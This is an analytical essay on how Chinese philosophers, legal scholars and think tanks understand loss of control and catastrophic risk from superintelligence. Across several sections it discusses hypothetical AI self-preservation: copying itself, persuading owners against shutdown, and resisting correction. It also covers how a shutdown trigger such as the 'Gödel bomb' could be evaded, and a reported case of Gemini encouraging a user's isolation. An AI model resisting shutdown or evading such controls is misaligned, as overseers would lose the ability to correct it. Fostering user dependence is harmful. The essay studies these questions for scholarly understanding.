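# How Chinese scholars understand catastrophic AI risk and loss of control

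## What Chinese scholars mean by loss of control, and where they write about it

Since the late 2010s, Chinese philosophers, legal scholars, Marxist theorists and political scientists have written extensively about what advanced artificial intelligence could do to humanity. They discuss superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field), catastrophic risk (harm on a very large scale, whether or not humanity survives it) and loss of control (when people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system). Often in the same article, they also discuss jobs, inequality and who owns the machines. Nearly all of this work is in Chinese, and foreigners who come across it mostly do so through English abstracts, which can mislead because several key terms have no single English equivalent.

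### The words

The Chinese term for loss of control is 失控 (*shikong*), literally "lose control". People also use it for skidding cars, wildfires and tempers. It works as an intransitive verb, so a Chinese author can write that AI 失控, "AI goes out of control", without saying who controlled it before, or whether anyone did.

Scholars use 失控 (loss of control) for quite different things. Yang Qingfeng, a philosopher of technology at Fudan University in Shanghai, first applied it to the machine itself. In *Superintelligence*, Yang and Zhou (2024) warned that superintelligence carries a risk of 失控. Two years later, he led a think-tank report on the ethics of superintelligence, *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which groups 失控 with misuse among the things that go wrong when people use a tool. The report contrasts these tool risks with the deeper ones that superintelligence brings.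 Searching for 失控 would therefore miss the report's most alarming passages, though it would find the article's.

安全 (*anquan*) means both safety, freedom from accidents, and security, protection from adversaries. Yang and colleagues use it for "safety" when translating the title of the *International AI Safety Report*, but it means "security" in the Chinese name of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), a Beijing think tank. *Existential Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Yao and Zhang, 2024) recommends that China coordinate the development and the 安全 of AI, using a stock phrase of Chinese policy that official translators usually render as "development and security". The paper's English abstract uses "safety" instead. Either translation is correct, but an American reader would probably picture different people doing safety work and security work. Engineers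 divide the term differently. For example, *面向安全治理的大语言模型风险分析与应对策略研究* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) separates 内生安全 ("inborn" safety, which concerns faults arising inside a language model) from 应用安全 (safety in use). A count of Chinese articles on "AI 安全" therefore combines work on hacking, forbidden content, national defence, malfunctions and runaway systems.

"Existential risk", in English the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's future, is harder still. The plainest rendering, 存在风险 ("existence risk"), is awkward because in everyday Chinese the same characters mean "there is a risk". Several other terms compete:

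- 生存性风险 (*shengcunxing fengxian*), "survival-type risk". Yao and Zhang use it in their Chinese title. They do mean extinction, as the possible end of the process, but under the same heading they put social problems that AI has already caused, including problems of employment.
- 存在论风险 (*cunzailun fengxian*), "theory-of-being risk", or ontological risk: the risk that AI changes what it is to be human and humanity's place in the world, even if nobody dies. Yang and colleagues set it against 经验性风险, "empirical risks" such as misinformation, AI hallucination and deception.
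- 生存论 (*shengcunlun*), "theory of existence", where the existence in question is lived human existence, as in the philosophy of Martin Heidegger. Yang (2025), in *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析*, has both words in one sentence of the abstract: a 存在论 rupture gives rise to a 生存论 problem. An English translator could defensibly write "existential" for either. The journal's translator chose "ontological" for 存在论.
- 灾难性风险 (*zainanxing fengxian*), "disaster-type risk", or catastrophic risk. This is the most stable of the four. It appears in the Chinese title of Yang (2025), in *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures*, where Yang assigns "existential problem", "ontological risk" and "catastrophic risk" to three different branches of learning.

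When an English abstract from China uses the word "existential", the article may be about jobs or Heidegger, so the word is not good evidence that the article is about extinction.

### The Tsinghua glossary

Since October 2019, CISS and the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, have run an unofficial dialogue between Chinese and American experts on AI and international security, which had held 14 rounds by August 2026. The two sides repeatedly misunderstood each other's terms, or at least expected to, and began exchanging definitions. The Chinese group's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) began with terms about weapons. At the twelfth round, in Munich in February 2025, each side defined nine terms from a list of 20, according to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

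*Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)*, dated 28 December 2025 and posted by CISS on 20 January 2026, is devoted to loss of control (失控). Li Qiang, who directs the Military Law Institute at China University of Political Science and Law, wrote the entry. Li finds that Chinese literature has "no established definition" of loss of control in the context of AI or, in the blunter Chinese text, that such a definition "does not yet exist". Authors generally treat the word as the opposite of control, so anything that falls short of their definition of control counts as 失控.

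So everything depends on the meaning of "control", which Li takes from two sources. A general dictionary defines it as mastering a thing and keeping it within bounds. A 2024 work on military command technology adds that the controller must be able to assess the thing clearly and accurately, and to correct the process as it runs. On the second account, people can lose control of a machine that has not disobeyed them, because they can no longer assess it well enough to correct it.

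Li derives two dimensions of loss of control from this. A system may stop working according to rules or human wishes, or humans may lose the ability to manage it. Either can easily happen without the other. A chatbot that invents a court case is not doing what its makers wanted, though they can still switch it off. A trading program may do what its designers wanted, but too fast for anyone to supervise. Li proposes that loss of control exists when an AI system does not pursue the objectives humans intended, or when humans cannot effectively oversee it and intervene, so both examples count.

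The examples use the term even more broadly. The first, which Li quotes from an official Chinese framework, is an AI that leaps ahead unexpectedly, gathers resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with humanity for control. (The Chinese heading puts "self-awareness" in quotation marks; the English version does not.) The second is an agent that drifts off its preset path. The third is loss of control over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles, where extremists use a model to learn how to build them. In this third case, governments lose control of the knowledge, even though the model may be entirely obedient.

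Li also offers two tests from international law for deciding when a state is responsible for an armed group, and suggests putting "the AI system" in the group's place. A state has "overall control" if it organises, coordinates or plans the group's military actions, besides paying for, training or equipping it. "Effective control" requires proof that the state ordered the particular act. Li doesn't choose between the tests, but the choice matters. The operator of an AI agent that works out its own steps toward a goal could have overall control, since the operator plans and coordinates the work, but would often lack effective control, because nobody ordered the specific step. If effective control were the test, the rule that any shortfall from control is 失控 would already cover much of the ordinary use of agents in 2026.

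The finding that no definition exists looks too strong. Li describes no search of CNKI, the main database of Chinese academic journals, and the entry itself quotes a Chinese white paper's account of "behavioural loss of control" in AI agents. It seems more accurate to say that there is no agreed definition. English-language scholars have much the same problem. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reports that neither the AI literature nor other safety-critical industries offer enough support for a common, clear definition. Mueller and Snell (2026) complain that even people who discuss loss of control extensively skip the question of what control is, and they propose to base the concept on setting and getting goals. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) notes that some researchers have in mind a sudden breakout from a laboratory and others a gradual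 disempowerment of humanity.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, released that February, is the nearest thing to an international reference. Liu and Yuan (2026) explained to Fudan's readers in *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report* that more than 100 experts from over 30 countries and international organisations compiled it under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report defines loss of control as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A system would need the capabilities to undermine control, a propensity to use them to do so, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. The experts disagree widely about how likely this is.

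Li's definition has no such threshold. It covers a system that misbehaves and is patched the next day, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explicitly separates loss of control from today's unintended outputs. The report's chapter also leaves aside "passive" loss of control, in which people hand over so many decisions that they gradually lose control. Li's wording could include that if people had become unable to intervene. The framework passage that Li quotes includes self-awareness, whereas the report defines the relevant capabilities only by observable outputs and effects and makes no assumption about consciousness. A Chinese expert and a foreign expert could therefore both sign a statement about preventing loss of control while one has faulty agents in mind and the other an irreversible takeover.

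### Where the work appears

Academic careers in China depend heavily on publishing in "core" journals (核心期刊), the titles on lists that universities consult when they hire and promote. *Social Sciences in China* (中国社会科学) ranks near the top, and Yang's article on whether AI develops continuously takes up sixteen pages of its November 2025 issue. This suggests that superintelligence has become a respectable subject for a philosopher. *跨越核技术类比陷阱* (Su and Jia 2025), which criticizes the habit of comparing AI with nuclear technology, appeared in 国际政治研究, an international relations journal. Less prestigious outlets also matter, though their articles don't carry the same weight. Yao and Zhang's article on existential risk, for example, takes up five pages in a technical journal that belongs to a research institute of a state electronics company.

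Chinese universities generally have a school of Marxism, which teaches the compulsory political courses and whose staff publish a lot on technology and capital. Their journals cover a broader range of subjects than the titles suggest. Yang and colleagues, for example, cite *Marxism and Reality* (马克思主义与现实) for a Chinese introduction to the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk. Law schools contribute work on liability and draft legislation, and occasionally, as with Li, on war. University think tanks publish reports, which come out faster than journal articles and are often written for an event. Yang and colleagues' report, for example, came out for a forum at the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai. CISS says its purpose includes "policy suggestions for decision-making".

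The Communist Party's theory publications are not academic and don't use peer review. *Qiushi*, the journal of the Central Committee, and *Study Times*, the newspaper of the Central Party School, publish leaders' speeches and approved interpretations of policy, and scholars borrow vocabulary from them. The formula about development and 安全 is one example. Another is 底线思维 ("bottom-line thinking"), a favourite phrase of Xi Jinping's that means preparing for the worst case. *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (Weng 2025), by a doctoral student at the Central Party School, starts from that phrase and argues for safeguards against an AI "Chernobyl". The phrase makes the article politically acceptable, but the argument about transparency, safety thresholds and redundancy is the student's own.

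### What shapes the writing

In their footnotes, Su and Jia acknowledge a youth grant from the National Social Science Fund, and Weng acknowledges a major project of the same fund on the rule of law in national security. The office that runs the fund reports to the Party's propaganda department. Su and Jia used their grant to criticize an analogy popular with policymakers as well as academics, so receiving a grant does not mean that the fund dictates a scholar's conclusions. Funding probably has more effect on which questions scholars choose and how applicants frame them.

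In *Chinese Assessments of AI* (Arcesati and Creemers, 2024), a pair of commentaries on translated Chinese texts, Rogier Creemers describes how experts close to the state usually approach a new technology. They study its features, identify its benefits and risks, and prescribe how the authorities can guide it towards existing policy goals. Yang and colleagues partly follow this pattern in their report. They name building China into a science and technology power as the final aim of their approach to AI ethics, and they sort ethical issues by whether they hinder innovation, fit with it or promote it. Within this conventional frame, they then make the unconventional argument that superintelligence will bring about a "leap" in human existence which ordinary risk management cannot handle.

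Political limits are harder to see because they mostly keep articles from being submitted at all. Chinese journals need a state licence and a supervising institution, which is responsible for what they print. An article can blame capital, foreign platforms or American policy for the dangers of AI. Rebecca Arcesati observes that more people in China came to see AI leadership as a tool of American hegemony after Washington restricted exports of advanced chips. But a mainland journal would be very unlikely to print the argument that the Party itself could not be trusted with superintelligence.

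Scholars who write in English for foreigners sometimes have a diplomatic purpose. Dong (2025) published *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* for foreign readers in *China Daily*, a state-owned newspaper, and CISS then put a Chinese summary on its website. The English edition of Yang's report is dated a month before the Chinese one. The two versions of a bilingual text can also differ in meaning. In the Chinese version of Li's glossary entry, developers "regularly test" their models for signs of potential loss of control, but in the English version they "will be required to". Someone who read only the English might report that the entry describes a proposed legal duty.

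These publications are limited evidence of what scholars privately believe. Readers can infer almost nothing about an author's convictions from an official formula in an opening paragraph, and nothing from the absence of criticism of the state. Article counts measure what authors found worth submitting and editors were willing to print, which may be very different from what people say in private. An argument is better evidence when an author keeps making it without needing to. Yang, for example, has written about superintelligence year after year, and *Superintelligence and the Resolution of Ontological Dilemmas* (Yang 2026) argues against colleagues who regard the whole subject as a new sales pitch or a form of entertainment. Such open disagreement also suggests that no authority has settled the answer, at least on the philosophical questions.

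### How the debate grew

- **2016–2017.** AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beats the South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol in Seoul in March 2016. In May 2017 it beats Ke Jie, the top-ranked Chinese player, in Wuzhen. The matches bring AI to a wide Chinese public, academics included.
- **2020.** Wang (2020), in *人工智能风险研究*, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, still describes AI risk as a research field in urgent need of opening up, and suggests founding a discipline of "machine risk studies".
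- **2022–2023.** OpenAI releases ChatGPT in November 2022. Chinese writers on national security, labour and public opinion take up generative AI.
- **2024.** "Superintelligence" and "existential risk" appear in the titles of Chinese academic articles such as those of Yang and Zhou and of Yao and Zhang.
- **2025.** In April Yang's group at Fudan launches a report called *Superintelligence: A Minority Report*, a title that suggests how they saw their standing. In November Yang's article appears in *Social Sciences in China*.
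- **2026.** CISS posts its entry on loss of control in January. In May the Chinese and American presidents agree to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. In June Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance announces Yang's book on the risks of superintelligence in CGAIG's *New Book Release丨Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), with a recommendation warning that every response strategy in it "may prove ineffective".

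## Superintelligence as a change in human existence: Zhao Tingyang and Yang Qingfeng

Zhao Tingyang and Yang Qingfeng have made the fullest philosophical case in Chinese that superintelligence is dangerous in a different way from biased algorithms, lost jobs or even weapons. Zhao, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences in Beijing, is an influential political philosopher known for his theory of 天下 (*tianxia*, "all under heaven"). Yang, the Fudan philosopher, borrows Zhao's vocabulary but disputes some of it. Both treat extinction as one possible outcome of a larger change, in which humanity would no longer be the only being that makes rules and produces knowledge. That change could happen without anyone dying.

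### Near and distant worries

In 2018 Zhao published a long essay that separated AI's near-term dangers from its distant ones. Ding introduced it to English readers in *ChinAI Newsletter #14*, asking in the headline whether Zhao was "The Bostrom of China", a reference to Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014). Ding lists four near-term worries: unemployment, the alienation of people from one another, AI weapons, and a paradox about self-driving cars that Zhao distinguishes from the trolley problem.

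In discussing unemployment, Zhao argues that Marx failed to predict high technology. That is open to dispute, since Marx's notebooks of 1857–58 already imagine factories where the worker only watches over the machinery. Zhao doesn't expect unemployment to be the main problem. He has written that the industrial revolution, automation and the internet all put people out of work, and that each time the unemployment passed. This argument is shaky for someone who is nearly certain that future AI will be vastly more powerful than humans, because the people it displaces may have no other work to move into.

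Superintelligence is the distant worry, and the one that Zhao treats as an existential risk, according to Ding. Zhao sets out conditions for living with it safely. First, people would need practically boundless energy, for instance from extremely efficient solar power, so that humans and machines don't compete for it. Second, engineers would have to build in a kind of bomb that destroys an AI system when it tries to modify its own program. Third, the world would need a *tianxia* political system.

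### Why Zhao fears self-awareness more than ability

Zhao (2019) argues in *How Could AI Develop Its Self-consciousness?* that the danger of AI will come from its self-consciousness, not its capacity. Machines have always outdone people at the tasks they were built for, which is why people build them. An AI becomes a threat once it can reflect on its own system, because it would then know how to remake that system with new rules. Zhao worries especially about an AI that invents a language with the full range of a human one, because such a language can describe and redefine anything, including the AI's own program.

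Zhao developed this in a short 2022 book, *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence*. The myth is the arrival of a conscious superintelligence, and the elegy is for humanity. According to Zhou's review, *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*, Zhao thinks a machine with free will could change social norms as well as its own programs to suit its needs. Zhao also draws a comparison with the creation story, in which God could safely make creatures with free will because he remained infinitely stronger than they were. People who built a conscious machine more powerful than themselves would not have that protection.

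Zhao doesn't think ordinary progress leads to superintelligence. A technical upgrade improves what a thing does, while an existential upgrade turns it into a higher kind of being. Zhao points out that viruses and fish have evolved to near perfection without an existential upgrade. Today's computers are Turing machines, which follow preset rules. He argues that a mathematical system never reflects on itself unprompted, and that Kurt Gödel had to impose self-reference on it. Someone would similarly have to give a Turing machine the ability to reflect on itself. Without that ability, a machine asked for the last decimal of pi would go on calculating forever.

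This is the weakest part of the case. Gödel's sentence is an ordinary formula of arithmetic that existed before anyone found it. The logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that a program can obtain its own text and compute with it. Today's chatbots, which run on ordinary computers, reply that pi has no last decimal. If the barrier Zhao describes does not exist, the step he fears could happen without anyone deciding to take it.

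A bigger problem is Zhao's claim that humans can control any machine that lacks self-awareness, however powerful it is. Even without an inner life, a system pursuing a badly chosen goal could resist correction because correction would get in the way of that goal. Anyone who took Zhao's test literally would not worry about an immensely capable system until someone showed that it was conscious, which may be impossible.

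Zhao argues more convincingly that AI would be most dangerous if it could learn human desires, emotions and values, because all hostility rests on them. Human values, in his view, include the ones people fight wars over. This goes against much of the technical literature, since engineers usually hope that teaching a machine human values will make it safe. Wang Xiaoyang and Ma Xun of Xiamen University are more hopeful in *From a Homo-intelligence Society to a Hetero-intelligence Society*. They defend the theoretical case for conscious AI and use evolutionary theory and game theory to argue that humans and such machines could live together in harmony. But cooperation in game theory usually depends on each side having something to offer or withhold, and it is hard to say what humans would have.

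### Why nobody stops

The Berggruen Institute's *Intelligence and Wisdom*, a press release for a Chinese essay collection of March 2020, lists a contribution by Zhao whose title describes the limitless advance of technology as a possibly dangerous gamble. Zhao thinks people would build conscious AI despite the danger because they believe they are free to define themselves, an idea he traces to Descartes and Kant. In his view, anyone who believes this will want the best available version of humanity, which leads almost inevitably to gene editing and AI. Medieval scholars studied creation to understand God and ended up putting humanity in God's place, and Zhao thinks modern people may displace themselves in the same way.

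He adds that what is reasonable for each individual often isn't reasonable for humanity, and that modern societies measure value by the individual. Each person, company or country therefore has a reason to continue developing AI, even if all of them would prefer that everyone stopped.

*Tianxia* is meant to solve this. Zhou describes it as a non-exclusive world system that secures peace and the shared interests of people from different cultures. It would control capital and power and use a global authority to restrict high-risk behaviour. But on Zhao's own account, people find it nearly impossible to choose what is best for humanity as a whole, and founding a world authority would be such a choice. Meeting the energy condition with unlimited sunlight would remove one cause of conflict, but a machine that didn't want to be switched off would still be in conflict with people who wanted to switch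 it off.

Han Shuifa, a philosopher at Peking University, takes almost the opposite view of the self-made human. In *人工智能时代的人文主义* ("Humanism in the age of artificial intelligence", 2019), he grants that superintelligence could dominate, enslave or even eliminate humanity. But he objects that people commonly deny that human nature must change while despairing of coping with AI. He argues that humans have raised their intellectual powers by inventing machines, and that from now on they must knowingly promote their own evolution. Zhao would call this deliberate evolution the gamble itself. Han's optimism depends on human improvement keeping up with the machines, and the past improvement he cites doesn't establish that it will.

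Zhao's alarm is not typical of Chinese philosophers either. An essay in the magazine Noema reports that many of them aren't convinced that machine intelligence will exceed human intelligence. Even the AI researcher Zeng Yi, who puts safety first in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), wrote for the 2020 collection about building a harmonious society of humans and AI.

### What counts as an ontological event

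Zhao's most influential contribution is probably the concept of an "ontological event" (存在论事件). *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (Yang, Chen et al., 2026), the English edition of the Fudan report, cites two versions. In 2022 Zhao called an event ontological if it contains the starting point of a new problem and gives human life and thought a new origin. In a 2023 article on historicity in *Social Sciences in China*, he revised the definition to an event powerful enough to change the structure of a civilisation and people's mode of existence. Such an event may be an invention, a system of thought, an institution or a belief.

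Farming and writing would count as ontological events by either test, so such an event need not be bad. The fear of superintelligence rests on a further claim, which Zhou finds in the first chapter of the 2022 book, that the existence of AI could put human existence at risk. Zhao calls this problem "de-existence".

The 2023 version also turns a difference in kind into a difference in degree. If AI ended paid work for most people, that would surely change the structure of civilisation, so it too would be an ontological event. Unemployment, Zhao's near-term worry, could then become severe enough to belong in the category he reserves for his distant worry, superintelligence. Philosophers who use "ontological" to distinguish superintelligence from social harms need another reason for the distinction.

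### Yang's three ruptures

Yang tries to supply that reason. In a November 2025 article in *Social Sciences in China*, he criticizes what he calls the continuity thesis (连续论), the assumption that narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence are stages of a single progression. He finds four claims in it. The first is that types of AI turn into one another as tools improve. The second is that machine intelligence rises steadily, first imitating humans, then matching and finally passing them. The third is that general intelligence is reached through a series of steps, with programmable computers as the first, deep learning as the fourth and instruction-tuned models as the sixth. The fourth is that superintelligence is the final step.

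The disagreement matters in practice because methods that work on today's systems should need only strengthening for future ones if AI develops continuously. If it doesn't, a safety record with weaker systems may be little guide to stronger ones. In *Reflections on the Continuum Theory of Artificial Intelligence and an Ontological Analysis* (the title given in the English abstract), Yang (2025) compares the development of AI to a rock with fissures that have yet to break fully, and names three of them.

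**The technological rupture** turns a tool into an agent. Yang's main example is RT-2, a robot-control model that Google DeepMind trained on robot movements and on image-and-language tasks from the internet. RT-2 could follow commands that were not in the robot data, such as putting an object on a particular number or icon. When it reasoned step by step, it could also work out which object would serve as an improvised hammer. Yang sees in this a degree of subjecthood and a route to machine consciousness. But choosing a makeshift hammer takes generalisation, and nothing in the experiment points to consciousness. The ability also came from training on more data of more kinds, so the continuity thesis can account for it.

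In **the philosophical rupture**, machines become knowers. Philosophers usually trace knowledge to perception, memory, induction and testimony. According to Yang, AI stores and encodes information without really remembering anything, yet it gives researchers new knowledge, as well as the false knowledge known as hallucination. A machine's experience comes from human data at first, but once machines learn from the physical world, and even from other species, they could have knowledge that no human body could have acquired. This seems the strongest of the three arguments because it doesn't depend on consciousness. People check a claim by tracing it to something that they or someone else could observe or work out, and they might be unable to do that with this sort of knowledge.

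**The ontological rupture** concerns existence itself. Zhao wrote of an "upgrade of being" (存在的升级), in which an invention opens up a new possible life and defines a new possible world. Yang thinks the phrase suits AI in general but suggests steady improvement, so he prefers a "leap of being" (存在的飞跃) for superintelligence. This is a little unfair to Zhao, who used "upgrade" to mean a change that steady improvement doesn't produce.

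The leap comes from Søren Kierkegaard, the Danish philosopher who wrote about Abraham's readiness to sacrifice his son at God's command. Yang says that people trust today's AI conditionally, but that they may have no choice except to trust superintelligence unconditionally, as Abraham trusted God. This would be reckless as advice, and as a prediction it implies that human oversight will already have ended.

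Yang concedes in his conclusion that the article is philosophical speculation about future possibilities and does not set out to prove that superintelligence is possible. This leaves him open to criticism from scholars who object to the term itself. Wu and Dong (2026) argue in *超级智能是AI领域的新"话术"吗* ("Is superintelligence just another buzzword in AI?") that the industry and parts of the media have hyped a vaguely defined concept to win resources, influence over public discussion and commercial dominance. In a reply in the same issue of the journal, Yang accepts that the media story can do harm, but says that dwelling on it distracts from what superintelligence would mean for existence. Both could be right, since companies can exaggerate a real danger. Wu and Dong's complaint about the definition still needs an answer, however, and Yang's account of superintelligence is not entirely consistent.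 His reply argues "from the standpoint of continuity" that superintelligence is the future stage of AI, but his article two months earlier argued against continuity.

### Asking a superintelligence to switch itself off

Yang's clearest test of whether a machine has stopped being a tool is how it reacts when someone decides to turn it off. People throw away a broken tool and owe it no explanation. A superintelligence might freeze in something like fear and wait to be turned off, copy itself to survive, or talk its owners out of it.

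His paper on catastrophic risk, published in September 2025, asks what could be done about the last two. It starts from the three rival concepts of risk that he assigns to philosophy, social science and natural science. Yang then reviews four technical responses:

- **Scientist AI**, an idea of Yoshua Bengio's, is a system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. Yang notes that many consider it too idealistic.
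- **Superalignment** means aligning systems more capable than the people aligning them. Yang thinks its logical foundation is solid, because many scholars regard value alignment as the best way to handle narrow and general AI, but it requires the weak to overcome the strong.
- **The data route** would feed models synthetic data until they suffered "model collapse", the decay that can follow when models learn from other models' output. This would slow the arrival of superintelligence. Yang calls it controversial.
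- **Distillation** would use a technique for training one model on another's output to weaken a superintelligence.

The obvious difficulty with the last two is that a developer would have to spoil its own product, and one willing to do so could simply not build it. Distillation normally produces a second, smaller model and leaves the original unchanged.

Yang also considers the "Gödel bomb", which he describes as a thought experiment that its proposer has abandoned. Yang's abstract doesn't name the proposer or say why the idea was abandoned. The proposer is most likely Zhao, whose 2018 essay called for a bomb that goes off when an AI system tries to modify its program, and who uses Gödel's self-reference in his argument about consciousness. This is an inference, because neither Ding nor Zhou uses the name "Gödel bomb". Yang believes the bomb would fail, and it is easy to see how. A machine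 able to rewrite itself might disarm the trigger first, or leave its own program alone and write a successor without one. A trigger sensitive enough to catch every change would also go off whenever the system learned something.

Yang instead proposes the principle of "humans as ends" (以人为目的). Under this principle, a superintelligence ordered to shut down would treat humans as its supreme end and switch itself off, without copying itself or trying to change anyone's mind. It would sacrifice itself, he writes, much as a person might. He distinguishes this principle from the familiar "human-centred" AI, which puts human reason or human dignity at the centre but doesn't require the machine to give anything up.

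Yang's principle mostly assumes the alignment it is supposed to secure. It works only if the machine puts it above every other goal and keeps it while redesigning itself. A superintelligence like that is already aligned in the respect that matters, and Yang doesn't explain how anyone would produce one. In the continuity article, published two months later, he asserts the points in dispute, namely that humans are the highest end for a superintelligence and that humans and machines are not by nature harmful to each other.

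Yang's principle of "humans as ends" doesn't imply that a superintelligence should accept shutdown, although one could defend "accept shutdown" as a target for engineers because it is narrower and easier to test than the whole of human morality. If a superintelligence ran a country's hospitals and an official ordered it to shut down at midnight, concern for the patients as ends might be a reason to refuse. Giving the official reasons to reconsider would also respect the official as a rational person, and Kant, from whom the phrase comes, would hardly object. Yang rules out persuasion, so he wants obedience to one particular command, which doesn't follow from the principle.

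A duty to destroy itself on request also conflicts with the three ruptures. Kant's rule protects every rational being, so if superintelligence really has crossed from tool to subject, it too would be an end, and this duty would treat it merely as a means. Yang seems to take this concern seriously, since Yang and Zhou wrote in 2024 that people must consider the fate of the machines as well as the future of humanity.

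### Spherical risk

Yang's group at Fudan took up these questions in two reports. The *Minority Report* of 2025 discussed technical and philosophical responses at length but only sketched an ethical one. The mid-2026 report develops the ethical response. Its nine outside advisers include Liu Yongmou of Renmin University, who regards superintelligence research as a fantasy.

Yang and colleagues at Fudan begin with the usual way of managing risk, which is to identify a danger, measure it and then govern it. Their example, a framework from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, sorts risks into misuse, loss of control, accidents and systemic risks, and sets yellow and red lines for them. They accept that this approach works for ordinary AI. With superintelligence, they argue, the risks have no clear boundaries, nobody can estimate their probabilities, and the technology changes the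 people who are supposed to measure them. They say ontological risk lies in a changed structure of existence, in which humans are "thrown" into intelligent systems and have to live with them. "Thrown" is Heidegger's term for how people find themselves in a world they didn't choose.

To describe that structure, they draw on Sloterdijk, who holds that people always live inside shared spaces that form them. He calls an intimate pair, such as a mother and child, a bubble. A nation or a religious community is a globe, and modern society is a foam of cells that touch but stay separate. Yang and colleagues argue that a person and an AI can form a new space of this kind, and they call the tension and instability inside it "spherical risk" (球状风险). On this view, the harm arises within a relationship that is changing who the person is, rather than reaching an already formed person from outside.

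Their example is Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old American who became emotionally attached to Google's chatbot Gemini in August 2025 and killed himself about two months later. His father sued Google. According to the report, Gemini cut him off from the real world, played a digital wife and encouraged him to believe that they could be together once he left his body. Yang and colleagues present this as established fact, although it is the subject of a lawsuit. They conclude that Gavalas and Gemini had formed a deformed bubble between a person with emotional needs and a chatbot with neither consciousness nor any capacity for responsibility.

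The concept covers something that checklists can miss, since months of conversation can change someone's judgement even if no single reply is dangerous. But the case is odd evidence about superintelligence, because Gemini in 2025 was not superintelligent, and the report itself calls it an unconscious algorithm. If a chatbot of that year could cause ontological risk, such risk doesn't require superintelligence, and the report can't assign empirical risks to ordinary AI and ontological risks to superintelligence. Researchers can also measure some of the danger by counting how many users become dependent or suicidal and comparing one design with another, as epidemiologists do with drugs. They can't measure in this way whether a society in which millions of people confide in machines is a worse one, so the report is partly right that the danger is beyond measurement.

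### Contracts with machines

The team's remedy is a contract that humans would "sign" with superintelligence. Yang and Zhou had proposed this in 2024, partly because they were dissatisfied with how other researchers understood alignment. They argued that some reduce it to embedding values and others to engineering. A contract would set limits and also let humans and superintelligence shape and understand each other.

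The 2026 report distinguishes two kinds of contract. States that banded together out of scarcity and fear made negative contracts, which a state may abandon once it grows strong enough. A positive contract, which Yang and colleagues call an intelligent contract, aims at a good life shared with machines. It differs from blockchain "smart contracts", which are programs that carry out a transaction when a condition is met. Yang and colleagues describe their approach as a move from one-way alignment to two-way "co-contracting".

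Software would continuously monitor for "ethical friction" between people and an AI system. If it found a conflict it could not resolve, it would suspend the matter and refer it to people for deliberation. The suspension relies on four-valued logic. Ordinary logic has two values, true and false. The best-known four-valued system, by the American logician Nuel Belnap, adds "both", for when sources contradict each other, and "neither", for when there is no information. Suppose a hospital's AI receives one record saying that a patient agreed to an operation and another saying that she refused. A two-valued program might have to pick one, whereas a four-valued program can mark the consent as "both" and wait for a person to decide. An "ethicist AI" with such contracts at its core would carry out the scheme.

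This is sensible engineering for present-day systems, since an AI that stops when its instructions conflict is better than one that guesses. It is much less convincing for superintelligence. Hobbes, whom the report discusses, thought that covenants were only words without a sword to enforce them. A superintelligence would be the stronger party by definition, and the report itself objects to negative contracts because strong parties leave them. Calling the contract positive doesn't give a superintelligence a reason to stay. It would have to want to honour the suspension, so the scheme assumes alignment, much as "humans as ends" does.

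The contract also has a problem on the human side. Spherical risk means that AI reshapes people's attention, feelings and judgement. Those same people would be deliberating over a suspended conflict, possibly with an AI's help, and Yang and colleagues don't explain how their judgement would stay independent. At one point they describe a more modest contract, centred on reflection about the relationship itself, in which designers and users would ask what kind of shared space they are creating and whether they want to live in it. People could agree on that among themselves, without a machine being a party to the contract.

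It would then matter which people control advanced AI. The Fudan team compare the technology giants that control it to Hobbes's Leviathan, the all-powerful sovereign. They also liken humanity to Faust, trading its independent judgement for efficiency and freedom from blame. They then turn to a contract between humans and machines, which doesn't treat the companies that own the machines as a separate party. In *从巨机器到超级智能* ("From the megamachine to superintelligence", 2026), Gu Chao and Zhao Tianyu argue that the greatest concern is "superpower" in the hands of a few technological monopolies, and that ethical norms and aligned algorithms won't be enough to check it. They want open-source audits, democratic governance and shared benefits, and they call this a move from AI ethics to AI politics.

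## Precaution and coexistence: Zeng Yi and arguments from Chinese tradition

A contract with a superintelligence, like the one the Fudan team proposes, holds only if the superintelligence is willing to keep it. Zeng Yi, a computer scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has proposed a way to make AI want to behave well and, in case that fails, a list of things it must never do. He runs an AI safety institute in Beijing and is one of the leaders of CnAISDA, China's national AI safety institute, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Several philosophers and social scientists share his hope that humans and advanced AI could live together, and draw on Confucian, Daoist or Buddhist ideas to support it.

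### Red lines for machines that fail

Zeng, Guan and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*, start from Nick Bostrom's ranking of risks by severity and scope. They split scope into "involvement", the share of humanity that an event affects, and "persistency", the time it takes for life to return to normal. They use "intensity" for how badly the event harms the people it reaches. An existential risk has the maximum value on all three. This definition is much narrower than Yao and Zhang's, which includes employment. It also fits Zhao Tingyang's worry badly. If humanity permanently lost its central place and nobody died, involvement and persistency would be at their maximum, but people might never agree on the intensity.

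Zeng and colleagues then keep only "AI-induced" risks, which AI directly causes. They exclude cases where the world collapses because it stopped developing AI, where a psychopath mistakes a chatbot's analysis for approval of a plan to kill everyone, and where a country launches nuclear strikes because it fears its rivals' AI. The last is a big omission, since fear of a rival's superintelligence is one of the more plausible ways AI could lead to a catastrophic war. They say future work should cover such cases.

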